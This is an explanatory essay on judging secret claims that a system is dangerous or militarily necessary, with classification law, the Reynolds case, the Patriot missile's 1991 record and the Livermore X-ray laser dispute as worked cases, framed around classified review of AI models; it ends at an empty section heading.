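# Verifying secret claims that an AI system is dangerous or militarily necessary

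## What is being claimed, and why the evidence is withheld

Governments and technology companies sometimes ask the public to accept that a system is dangerous, or that they need it, while keeping the evidence secret. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have made such claims about weapons and surveillance programmes for decades, and officials and developers have recently begun to make them about artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2026 President Trump told US agencies to build a classified test to determine which AI models qualify for a voluntary government review before release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Outsiders who cannot see the evidence can still ask how precise a claim is and whether anyone without a stake in it has checked it.

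### Capability, danger and necessity

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a certain thing, at a certain rate, under certain conditions. For example, a locksmith who invents a tool might claim that it opens a common front-door lock in under a minute, nine times out of ten, without damage. Anyone with the tool, a stopwatch and a box of locks can check this. The rate and conditions matter because a tool that opens new locks on a workbench may fail on a rusty one in the rain. If the locksmith said only that the tool opens locks, there would be hardly anything to refute.

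The locksmith then says that shops must not stock the tool, because burglars would buy it. This is a danger claim, meaning a claim that a capability would cause serious harm if people outside a trusted group had it. A stopwatch test can't establish this, because even a perfect lock-opener would change little if most burglars come in through the window. We would also need to know how many burglars would use the tool, what they can already do with a crowbar, and whether households could fit better locks in time.

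Suppose the town bans the tool, and the locksmith asks for an exemption, arguing that locked-out families cannot get home without it. This is a necessity claim, meaning a claim that a goal could not be reached without the system, or only with much greater difficulty or expense. It calls for a counterfactual test, which asks what would have happened if people had used the best available alternative instead. Here the tool should be compared with a drill and a replacement lock, not with leaving the family on the doorstep. If the drill takes ten minutes longer, the tool is useful and the town may reasonably want it, but it is not necessary.

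If a system fails a capability test, the claims that it is dangerous and that it is militarily necessary fail too, because both depend on that capability, but a successful test leaves both unproven. This gap is easy to miss when an official describes an impressive result and leaves the audience to infer the danger or the necessity. It is even easier to miss when the same people say that a system is too dangerous for everyone else and indispensable to themselves, although those two claims need separate evidence.

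### Who may see classified evidence

In the United States, presidents have set most of the rules on official secrecy by executive order. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress covered by statute. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which the Obama administration issued in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises classification. Its director, Michael Thomas, treated the order as the governing text in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

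An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be owned by the US government, produced by or for it, or under its control. It must also fall into a listed category, one of which covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security, which includes much technical testing. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The severity of the expected damage determines the classification level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

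The second condition excludes much of what an AI company knows about its own model, such as test results. Unless the government comes to control those results, they are ordinary private information that the company withholds by choice, and no classification rule limits what it may hide or for how long.

To read classified evidence, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility from an agency head or a delegate (the "clearance"), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance but no recognised need to know still may not read it. Here, a "cleared reviewer" is an outsider to whom officials have given legal permission to read classified evidence. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can also create special access programmes, which have stricter entry rules and deliberately few readers.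 The executive branch, which makes many of the claims, therefore also controls who can check them.

Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. But only someone who can read a document can tell whether its secrecy breaks this rule. Authorised holders may challenge a classification they believe improper, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Members of the public can request a review of specific records. Appeals of both kinds go to a panel of executive branch officials. ISOO reported more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half because agencies had missed their deadlines for responding. Because appeals take years, the prohibition does little to help anyone who has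 to judge a claim this month.

### The case for secrecy

Still, some evidence would do harm if published. In a convincing test of whether a model can break into computers, the model exploits a real weakness, and until someone repairs that weakness, a full report of the test shows others how to exploit it. Publication can also reveal what a state can detect. If a government releases a recording to prove that a rival tested a missile, the rival learns which sensor made the recording and can plan its next test to avoid that sensor.

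It is also hard to tell which parts of the evidence are harmless. Intelligence services piece together fragments, and a detail that means nothing to a judge or a journalist may be the one a foreign analyst lacks. US courts have repeatedly accepted this argument. Officials also have a reason to wait, because they can release a secret later but cannot undo its release.

These are good reasons to withhold some evidence from the public, but weaker reasons to withhold it from all outsiders. A panel of cleared experts, or in some cases a cryptographic check, can test a claim without making the evidence public.

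### Overclassification and selective disclosure

Critics have complained for decades that officials classify far too much. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, writes that the bipartisan Moynihan Commission found a deeply rooted "culture of secrecy" in the 1990s and asked Congress to require a demonstrable need for each secret. Congress largely ignored the advice. Harper also gives the last government-wide count, from 2017, of 58,501 original decisions, in which an official first declares something secret, and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carries existing secrets into a new document. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then stopped publishing totals because agencies' data were so poor. The volume makes it hard to believe that each decision received much thought, though it does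 not prove that any particular one was wrong.

A subtler abuse is selective disclosure, which means releasing the secret facts that support a claim and withholding those that do not. The Obama administration's order leaves room for this because the people who may declassify information include the official who classified it (if still in the same post), that official's successor, and their supervisors. An office that wants to defend a programme could, for example, release one success and keep nine failures secret without publishing anything false. Private companies can do the same with their own test results, and they need no declassification authority.

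### United States v. Reynolds

The leading American case on secret evidence in court arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber at Waycross, Georgia, on 6 October 1948. The plane had taken off to test secret electronic equipment and caught fire before it crashed, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

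The Air Force first refused to release the papers under a general regulation that kept accident reports internal. When the trial judge rejected that ground, the Secretary of the Air Force also argued that the aircraft and the people aboard had been on a highly secret mission. The Air Force's top lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment, but offered to let the survivors testify about anything unclassified. The judge ordered the government to show the papers to the court so that it could decide whether they were privileged. The government declined, so the judge treated negligence as established and awarded the widows a total of $225,000.

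The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Chief Justice Vinson reasoned that too much judicial probing would expose the secret, while none at all would invite abuse. He wrote that control over evidence "cannot be abdicated to the caprice of executive officers", so a court should decide from the surrounding circumstances whether there was a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters. If there was, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even alone in chambers. A litigant's strong need for the evidence would justify closer probing, but no need could overcome the privilege once the court was satisfied that military secrets were at stake.

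The justices reasoned that because the plane was testing secret equipment, a report on the crash would probably mention the equipment, and that the widows could question the survivors instead. The justices reached this conclusion without reading the report. About two months after the case went back to the trial court, the widows settled for $170,000, roughly three quarters of the original award.

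Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash. In 2000 she found through an internet search that the Air Force had declassified its accident records, and she ordered the file. Inside the Air Force (2003), a trade publication, reviewed the file and found no obviously sensitive material. The investigators had blamed the Air Force for ignoring orders to modify the bomber's exhaust assembly, the apparent source of the fire, and for failing to brief the civilians on emergency procedures.

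The families accused the government of having defrauded the Supreme Court. The justices declined in 2003 to reopen the case, and the families then sued in the lower federal courts and lost. On appeal, in *Herring v. United States* (2005), Judge Aldisert required the families to show that the sworn statements had no reasonable truthful reading. The Secretary had objected to disclosing the airplane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance", and Aldisert took "its" to mean the bomber as well as the equipment on board. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s. On that reading, the Secretary's objection covered a report about a faulty exhaust, so the fraud case failed.

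Aldisert did not decide whether the report contained anything worth hiding. He noted in passing that it named the electronics squadron and included the mission's requirement for an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. He thought it nearly impossible to know fifty years later what would have interested a Soviet spy. The trial judge had gone further and found that details of B-29 faults and their remedies could have harmed national security in the wrong hands. The Department of Justice conceded in its brief in *Herring v. United States* that the papers gave no details of the specific secret equipment. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called the military's sworn statements false.

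It is still unclear whether anyone lied, but this matters less than it might seem. If the privilege covered only the electronic equipment, a judge could have struck out a few lines and given the widows the rest. If it covered the workings of the bomber, the passages that best supported their case were secret. Someone had to read the report to determine which was true, and no judge did so while it could still help the widows. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, whose book on the case the Federation of American Scientists summarised, argues that the Court could properly have had a judge examine the report in private or let the widows' award stand.

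Courts still use the decision's framework for what lawyers now call the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court upheld a claim of the privilege as recently as 2022, in a case about a CIA detention site. Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor dissented, accusing the government of invoking the privilege to avoid embarrassment, Amy Howe reported for SCOTUSblog. Gorsuch cited the B-29 case as a warning against taking such claims at face value.

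### How far an assertion should move belief

A secret claim from a responsible official is some evidence that the claim is true. How much depends on how often officials would say the same thing if it were false. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. Officials call 90% of the dangerous systems dangerous, but they also say this of 60% of the harmless ones, out of caution, self-interest or honest error. They therefore raise the alarm over 270 dangerous systems and 420 harmless ones. Someone who hears the alarm about a system should put the chance that it is dangerous at 270 in 690, or about 39%, up from 30% before the alarm.

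If an independent test replaces the assertion and flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones, it flags 270 dangerous systems and 70 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged system is dangerous is then 270 in 340, or about 79%. The assertion catches real danger just as often, so the difference comes entirely from the test's fewer false alarms. In general, the odds of danger after a positive result are the starting odds (here 3 to 7) multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which dangerous and harmless systems are flagged, which is 1.5 for the assertion and 9 for the test.

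Selective disclosure can undo most of this gain. Suppose a developer runs five such tests, each with independent errors, and publishes only one positive result. Nearly all of the 300 dangerous systems will yield at least one positive result, but so will 41% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 287. A reader who does not know about the other four tests will put the probability that the system is dangerous at 79%, when it should be about 51%.

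Nobody knows the true rates for any real official or company. But the arithmetic indicates what to look for, and five questions cover most of it:

1. What was claimed: a capability, a danger or a necessity, and at what rate and under what conditions?
2. Who held the evidence, and what did they stand to gain or lose by the answer?
3. Who else could look at it, and did they see all of it or a selection?
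4. What did the examination find, if there was one?
5. What did the authorities decide in the meantime, and could they still reverse it once the evidence came out?

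## The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

The Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the American company Raytheon builds for the US Army. The Army deployed it in the 1980s against aircraft and later adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In early 1991, when a US-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. According to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), about 80 came down in or near the two countries, and Patriot crews fired at about 44 of them. No country had used a ballistic missile defence in combat before, and television networks showed the explosions worldwide. Six scientists wrote the paper after a panel of the American Physical Society asked them to examine the long argument about how well the system had worked.

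### The shrinking success rate

General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the US forces, once gave the Patriot's record as 33 for 33, and President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*. Near the end of the war, Bush also praised the system in a televised speech to workers at Raytheon's missile plant.

The overall success rate the Army claimed for the Patriot fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May 1991. In December 1991 the Army claimed over 80% for Saudi Arabia, where 28 of the 44 engagements took place, and over 50% for Israel, or about 69% overall. On 7 April 1992 Major General Jay Garner told a House subcommittee that the Army now claimed over 70% for Saudi Arabia and over 40% for Israel, or 59% overall. The Defense Department still held to these figures in 1999. Stars and Stripes (1992) reported that Garner nevertheless called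 the Patriot a "terrific success story" tactically, psychologically and politically.

The Army made these changes by rescoring the same engagements, and it kept the studies and the score for each Scud classified.

### What counted as a success

The Patriot interceptor of 1991 exploded near its target and sprayed metal pellets, which were likely to destroy a warhead only if the explosion came within about 5 to 10 metres. Iraqi engineers had made this harder, apparently by accident, when they lengthened the Scud's fuel tanks and lightened its warhead to extend its range. The modified missile flew faster than the Soviet missiles that the Patriot's designers had in mind, and it usually broke up on the way down. The warhead then fell ahead of a stream of debris, pieces of which could appear on the Patriot's radar as separate missiles.

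An official who said that a Patriot had intercepted a Scud might mean only that the interceptor had reached the expected place and exploded. The crew's computer recorded a probable kill when that happened, but it could not detect whether any of the interceptor's pellets had hit the Scud. The Patriot office's chief engineer told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance. At that distance the chance of a kill was very low or zero, but the system would still record a probable kill.

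Steven Hildreth's *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992), which the Congressional Research Service prepared for the House hearing, sets out the stricter terms the Army used in its later studies. In a "warhead kill", the Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode, burn or fail to go off. In a "mission kill", it diverted the Scud enough to prevent significant damage in the defended area. The Army counted both as successes, but Israel counted only the destruction of the warhead, because a Scud diverted from one Tel Aviv neighbourhood was likely to land in another.

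The rate for the same 44 engagements depends heavily on the definition and on how much evidence one demands:

| What counts as a success | Engagements out of 44 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted, at any level of Army confidence | 26 | 59% |
| Warhead destroyed or disabled, at any level of Army confidence | 22 | 50% |
| Warhead destroyed or disabled, with high Army confidence | about 11 | 25% |
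| Warhead destroyed or disabled, with strong evidence according to GAO | about 4 | 9% |

Even a confirmed dud was weak evidence that a Patriot had stopped a Scud. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) reports that some Scuds broke up and landed with dud or partly burned warheads although no Patriot had engaged them. When this happened after a Patriot launch, the Army could score it as a kill. A counterfactual test would have estimated how many of those warheads would have failed without a Patriot launch.

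### Checks on the ground in Israel

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute with an article in the winter 1991/92 issue of *International Security*. Using Israeli press reports, he compared the damage from Scuds before and after the Patriots arrived, and found more damage afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, and damage also depends on where missiles fall, but the increase was hard to reconcile with a system that stopped 96% of the Scuds.

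The Israeli military had better evidence, which Reuven Pedatzur (1992) described to the House subcommittee in *The Israeli Experience Operating Patriot in the Gulf War*. Pedatzur, a defence journalist and reserve fighter pilot, had interviewed members of the air force's team of experts. Squads with optical instruments watched from high points and followed the warheads down, and survey teams reached the impact sites quickly enough to tell warhead damage from debris damage. The experts also placed about ten cameras around Tel Aviv, filmed the radar screens inside the Patriot batteries, and met daily to review the previous night's interception attempts.

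On the night of 25 January, Iraq fired seven missiles at Israel. The radars showed each one as three or four targets, and the crews launched 27 Patriots without hitting a warhead. The team later found that the Patriot's fuse suited closing speeds of up to about 2,100 metres per second, but the Patriot and the Iraqi missile closed at about 3,500, so the Patriot exploded after the warhead had passed. Changes to the software did not raise the hit rate.

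Pedatzur said that the Israeli work had produced no authenticated proof that a Patriot hit or destroyed any warhead. General Avihu Ben-Nun, who commanded the air force during the war, said that one warhead was evidently hit and two others were perhaps damaged. Pedatzur did not speak for his government, and Israeli secrecy rules prevented him from naming most of his sources. But in 1993 the wartime defence minister, Moshe Arens, and the chief of staff, Dan Shomron, said on Israeli television that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, whereas the Army's rate of over 40% implies six or seven.

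### The Army's evidence under audit

Much less evidence existed for Saudi Arabia. The Army had not routinely run data recorders on its Patriot units, apparently because it feared they would cause malfunctions, and nobody searched the ground systematically. At the April 1992 hearing, Richard Davis testified for GAO (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992) about the two documents behind the Army's earlier claim of about 70%.

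The first was a spreadsheet that an Army training command had compiled largely from telephone calls. In several instances, crews reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. The manager responsible said he had meant it only to keep himself and his colleagues informed. The second was a draft report by an engineer who had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. He assumed that the Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found warhead damage on the ground, so he counted successes even where units had never looked for damage.

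Hildreth, who had seen the classified data books, told the subcommittee that the Army's own data and method would support a claim of one warhead kill. By then the Army had dropped the spreadsheet, collected more records and rescored the engagements, which produced the 59% figure.

GAO then reviewed the roughly 11 warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), published that September, found strong evidence of a warhead kill in about 9% of engagements. This evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes, and radar data showing that a Scud slowed sharply and shed debris after an interception. In another 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as tracking data that placed a Patriot close to a Scud. The summary once describes the 9% as a share of Patriot launches, but engagements must be the right base, because the 9% and 16%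 add up to the 25% of engagements that the Army had rated highly.

GAO concluded that the Army had not collected the data needed to establish any success rate for the Patriot, so the 9% figure is not GAO's estimate of how often the missile succeeded. The House committee was harsher and wrote that even the best-supported cases were open to serious doubt.

The people who scored the Patriot's engagements also had a stake in the result. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, they were nine officials from the Patriot Program Office and related Army offices, helped by Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis. The committee still attributed the first false reports mainly to the confusion of war, the misleading computer indicator and the lack of ground searches, and it thought Bush and Schwarzkopf had probably believed what they said. Other weapons' records were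 inflated too. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many postwar claims about the F-117 aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

### The argument over news video

Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis also tried to score the engagements from television footage, and published their fullest account as *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993). A news camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud warhead at the height of a typical first interception moved about 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol used this distance as their unit of measurement. In the first frame that showed a Patriot's fireball, they measured from the fireball's centre to the leading bright object, which they took to be the warhead. If the gap was at least three times the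 distance the warhead moved between frames, they called the attempt a clear miss.

The margin allows for the warhead's movement between frames. The Patriot might have exploded at any moment since the previous frame, so the warhead could have moved up to one step between the explosion and the next frame. That still leaves a gap of at least two steps, or about 140 metres when the camera views the path side-on, whereas the explosion had to occur within 10 metres of the warhead. From other angles the steps look shorter, but a warhead inside the fireball would stay covered for several frames, so it would not be counted as a clear miss.

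Lewis and Postol scored 24 of up to 32 filmed intercept attempts as clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the warhead, so they followed the object that emerged, to the ground where possible, and looked for the flash of an explosion. When they added less complete footage, they counted 28 failures and one uncertain case in up to 29 engagements. They found no warhead kills. After removing possible duplicates and the uncertain case, Sullivan and colleagues still counted 26 failures, while the Army admitted only 18 in the entire war.

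Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington research centre, told the House subcommittee that video would nearly always mislead, because the Scud would have moved on by the time the camera recorded the explosion, making a perfect interception look late. Sullivan and colleagues agreed that this could explain small gaps, but said the clear misses were too large for it to explain. Zimmerman had also estimated distances himself by assuming that the fireballs in the footage were about 9 metres wide, and he withdrew that analysis in 1993. An Army study concluded that the tapes contained no useful information about performance. Sullivan and colleagues called the study "cursory at best", and Lewis and Postol pointed out that it had relied almost entirely on edited newscasts.

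GAO sided with the critics on this question. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) says that nobody could rely on the tapes to determine how many Scuds the Patriot hit or missed. But GAO based this on interviews with experts and did not do its own technical review of the videos.

A better objection is that some of the flashes on the ground may not have been warheads exploding. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman raised it in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), when Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon. They accepted eight of the 29 cases as certain failures because the Scud had caused extensive damage. One of the eight was the Scud that destroyed a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where a software error had made the Patriot's tracking less accurate the longer the system ran (GAO, *Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992). In many of the remaining cases, the main evidence of failure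 was a flash, and they argued that a heavy object hitting the ground at high speed can produce one without any explosive. Tests of an anti-tank missile with no explosive warhead had produced similar flashes.

Sullivan and colleagues had rejected that explanation because the Army reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriots engaged, which they took to mean that the other warheads that reached the ground intact had exploded. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army called a warhead a "dud" only if it was recovered in good enough condition to confirm that it had not exploded, and that small craters showed others had not exploded either. They also said that in two of the supposed clear misses, investigators had recovered debris that had holes from Patriot fragments or contained Patriot parts.

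This reply weakens the strictest version of the case against the Army. When Sullivan and colleagues kept only the engagements with a ground flash or extensive damage, they counted 19 failures against the Army's 18, and 11 of the 19 had a flash but no report of extensive damage. One of the six scientists also had reservations about whether the bright object was the warhead. But doubts about flashes do not explain the large miss distances seen in the footage or supply the evidence that GAO found missing. The videos are therefore good evidence that many Patriots missed by a wide margin, but weaker evidence that none destroyed a warhead.

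Comparing the two sets of scores Scud by Scud could have settled much of this. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to do a study if the government gave it access to the classified data. The Defense Department declined in May, saying that another independent review would add little. Stein and colleagues had described the debris in two engagements, but readers could not check that account against the Army's files or see what those files held on the other 42.

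### Decisions made in the meantime

The wartime claims were useful to the United States, which wanted to keep Israel from attacking Iraq and had sent Patriots partly to reassure the Israeli public. *Placebo Defense*, a study of how advocates have argued for missile defence, judges that this worked, helped by nightly television pictures of apparent successes. Ben-Nun took a less charitable view of the claims than the House committee did. He thought the people who first reported the successes knew the reports were wrong, and that the reports were part of psychological warfare.

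The influence on budgets is documented, though its size is not. Hildreth wrote in April 1992 that official belief in the Patriot's effectiveness had helped to justify requests for money to improve it, increases for the Strategic Defense Initiative (the programme to defend the United States against ballistic missiles), and plans for a limited national missile defence. Officials based this view on a classified Army analysis sent to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney a few months after the war.

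We can only infer how much of that money Congress would have refused if it had heard 9% instead of 96%. Congress had strongly supported the Patriot's anti-missile role before the war. According to GAO's *Patriot PAC-3*, the Army later planned to spend $2.3 billion producing a new interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it, but a poor record in 1991 would have been as good a reason to buy one as a strong record. The effect on foreign sales is also an inference. Governments that had watched the broadcasts had an obvious reason to want the system, but that does not show that the official success rate persuaded any of them to buy it. Hildreth worried that allies who acquired Patriots might stake lives on a presumed level of protection.

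## The X-ray laser of the 1980s, a weapon claim made inside the classified world

Lewis and Postol could judge the Patriot's performance from news footage because it exploded over cities, but there was no such footage of the X-ray laser, which the government tested only in secret underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which the University of California ran for the Department of Energy, was developing the laser as a weapon against Soviet missiles. Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory and the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood promoted it to senior officials. Roy Woodruff, who managed the programme, thought they were exaggerating. All three men and the officials they were trying to persuade had clearances.

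### A bomb that aims its energy

A laser uses an outside source of energy, called the pump, to excite atoms. When light of the right wavelength passes an excited atom, the atom releases its energy as more light of the same wavelength, travelling in the same direction, so the beam grows as it crosses the material. Most lasers use mirrors to send the light back and forth many times. Ordinary mirrors reflect X-rays very poorly, so an X-ray laser has to build up its beam in a single pass along a thin rod. Exciting atoms enough to emit X-rays also takes more energy, and the atoms stay excited for less time. The science writer Jeff Hecht, in *The History of the X-ray Laser*, cites a 1975 estimate by Wood and his colleague George Chapline that the shortest wavelengths they considered would take about a watt per atom, delivered in an unattainably short pulse.

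A nuclear explosion gives off an extremely intense flash of X-rays, and Chapline eventually designed an experiment that used such a flash as the pump. The magazine Aviation Week published a leaked account of the proposed weapon in February 1981. About 50 rods, each 1 to 2.5 metres long, would surround a single bomb in space, and the system would point each rod at a different missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. When the bomb went off, its X-rays would excite the rods, and each rod would emit a pulse lasting billionths of a second before the blast destroyed it.

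The weapon's usefulness depended on its brightness, meaning how much power the beam carried and how little it spread. A beam that widens by one metre for every 100 kilometres it travels is 10 metres wide after 1,000 kilometres. With the same bomb, a beam that spread a tenth as much would deliver 100 times the energy to each square metre of the target. An X-ray laser could therefore produce a beam that was far too weak to destroy a missile.

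Livermore had tested the laser four times by the end of 1983. Equipment failed in the first test, in 1978. Hecht writes that both designs tested in November 1980 worked. The sensors failed in the third test, on 26 March 1983, three days after President Reagan gave the speech proposing what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The fourth test, on 16 December 1983, gave more evidence that the rods were producing laser light.

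### The letters Teller sent and the letters Woodruff did not

Six days after the December test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. The letter was classified, but GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) contains extracts from it and from later letters, with the secret details removed. Teller told Keyworth that three factors measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering.

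Woodruff drafted a correction on 28 December. He wanted to change the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", which implied a weaker grasp of the physics, and to add that nobody had established a military use for the laser. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who would not misread the letter and who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

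Woodruff was less consistent than this draft suggests. On 13 January 1984 he sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum that said two of the three results were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions" and described only the third as qualitative. GAO found no agreed threshold for calling a match "quantitative", so a reader could not tell from either term how close the results had been. But Woodruff also wrote that scientists needed more data before they could judge whether a weapon was feasible. In February he met Keyworth briefly to clarify Teller's letter.

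Teller made much larger claims a year later, when he wrote on 28 December 1984 to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. Livermore had not yet reached the brightness goal of its original design, Excalibur, but Teller wrote mainly about Super-Excalibur, a newer idea with a far higher goal. He told Nitze that "a single X-ray laser module the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles came into its field of view. He included qualifiers such as "in principle" and "considerable luck". Livermore had begun experiments on some components but had never tried the concept in a nuclear test.

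In a reply to Nitze dated 31 January 1985, Woodruff wrote that at current funding Livermore could not reach even Excalibur's brightness within the century. He wrote that it could with about $150 million a year for several years, but that a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He called a weapon like the one Teller described "Not impossible, but very unlikely."

Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send this letter either. He told GAO that he had no problem with the technical comments, but that Woodruff should not ask an arms negotiator for money when budget requests went through the Department of Energy. He suggested that Woodruff make his case in person. Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze on 7 February and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left nothing in writing. He assumed that Batzel would also object to a letter to McFarlane, so he did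 not write one.

On 23 April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Woodruff objected that Wood overstated the energy and efficiency achieved in the tests and used artists' drawings that made a theoretical calculation look like a reliable weapon. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey. Of the four officials, Keyworth and Nitze heard Woodruff's objections in person, McFarlane and Casey never heard them from him, and none received the letters he wanted to send.

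Woodruff asked for reassignment on 29 October 1985. In a grievance that reached the press two years later, he wrote that staying on had lent his "personal technical credibility" to Teller and Wood's statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). He also accused Batzel of demoting him to an entry-level analyst's job and ordering that he get no visible assignments.

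### The reflectors that glowed

Wood's figures for Casey came from test results that Livermore soon had to revise. The laboratory's instrument measured how brightly a set of beryllium reflectors shone when the laser beam struck them. The reflectors sat close to a nuclear explosion, and anything in them that glowed when heated would add to the reading and make the laser look brighter than it was.

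George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, raised this possibility in an internal memo after the December 1983 test. Physicists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory in New Mexico, noticed the same problem when they reviewed the results of a test in March 1985. They added a calibration to one of their own tests to separate the reflectors' glow from the laser's light, and found that oxygen in the reflectors was producing a false signal.

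The Los Angeles Times reported the fault that November, shortly before Livermore's next test, a $30 million explosion code-named Goldstone. Representatives Edward Markey and Bill Green and 28 other members of Congress asked the Defense Secretary to postpone the test until Livermore had fixed the problem (*30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*, Los Angeles Times). The Pentagon refused, saying that Goldstone was the proper place to deal with the technical issues from the previous test (*Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*, Los Angeles Times).

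Markey and Green then asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) says that there was no "design flaw" as such, but that GAO "cannot explain the basis for our conclusion in this unclassified document". GAO confirmed that past measurements of the laser's absolute power had been inaccurate, and it credited Livermore's own scientists with raising the doubts. It saw no reason to have delayed the Goldstone test. The congressmen also asked whether an accurate instrument would have taken another six months, as the press had reported, but the Department of Energy's answer and GAO's evaluation of it were classified.

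Livermore did tell its sponsor about the error. GAO found that laboratory officials presented the March results to the SDI office in June 1985 and returned with revised data in July. This contradicts a complaint in the press that the July briefing relied on the old charts.

The Goldstone test, on 28 December 1985, used a different reflector made of hydrogen gas and showed that the beam was dimmer than Livermore had thought. By one account, it had at most a tenth of the predicted output. Attempts to focus the beam also failed. The Department of Energy maintained that every classified review had agreed the rods produced laser light, and the critics GAO interviewed did not dispute this. Even if the reviews were right, Livermore was still far from having a beam that could destroy a missile.

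### What GAO compared in 1988

After Woodruff's grievance became public, Representative George Brown asked GAO to look into the claims themselves. GAO reviewed Livermore's files from 1981 to 1987, interviewed the main participants, and compared Teller and Wood's statements to officials with those made by the laboratory's management, including Woodruff. It found that most of the statements Woodruff had challenged were similar to management's own. Since 1982, for example, Livermore had given dates for reaching Excalibur's brightness that fitted Teller's timetable, although those dates assumed funding that never arrived. Woodruff also began to mention the Super-Excalibur goal in presentations soon after Teller's 1984 letters.

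This damages Woodruff's case, but it does not show that Teller was right. GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard of comparison without verifying them, and did not try to determine whether either side was right. It also did not search the records for anything like the claim about the desk-sized weapon, because the weapon was a possible use of something that existed mainly in theory. Batzel had told a House committee in February 1986 that no data supported the claim, and told GAO that none refuted it either.

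GAO also asked Livermore scientists for their opinions, and they disagreed about most of the disputed statements. Most of those with a view on how soon Livermore might achieve Super-Excalibur thought Teller's timetable "conceivable or not impossible", especially with considerable support. Woodruff had also called the desk-sized weapon "not impossible". That phrase could describe a chance of one in two or one in a thousand, and an official deciding whether to pay for the weapon would have needed to know which was nearer.

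Defenders of the laboratory treated the affair as an honest disagreement. A University of California official called it "a valid difference of opinion" between optimists and a more conservative scientist. George Dacey and John Foster, two physicists who investigated for the Department of Energy in 1987, concluded that Teller and Wood had spoken as individuals and not for Livermore. The officials Teller and Wood had addressed, including Keyworth, McFarlane and Nitze, said they had not been misled.

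Woodruff called the department's inquiry "a quick, perfunctory look-see". Representative Pete Stark called the GAO review "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). GAO refused. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, had written a letter saying that Woodruff's unsent letters gave a frank and balanced description of the programme, but GAO did not publish Kidder's letter with its report.

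### Cleared reviewers who were not independent

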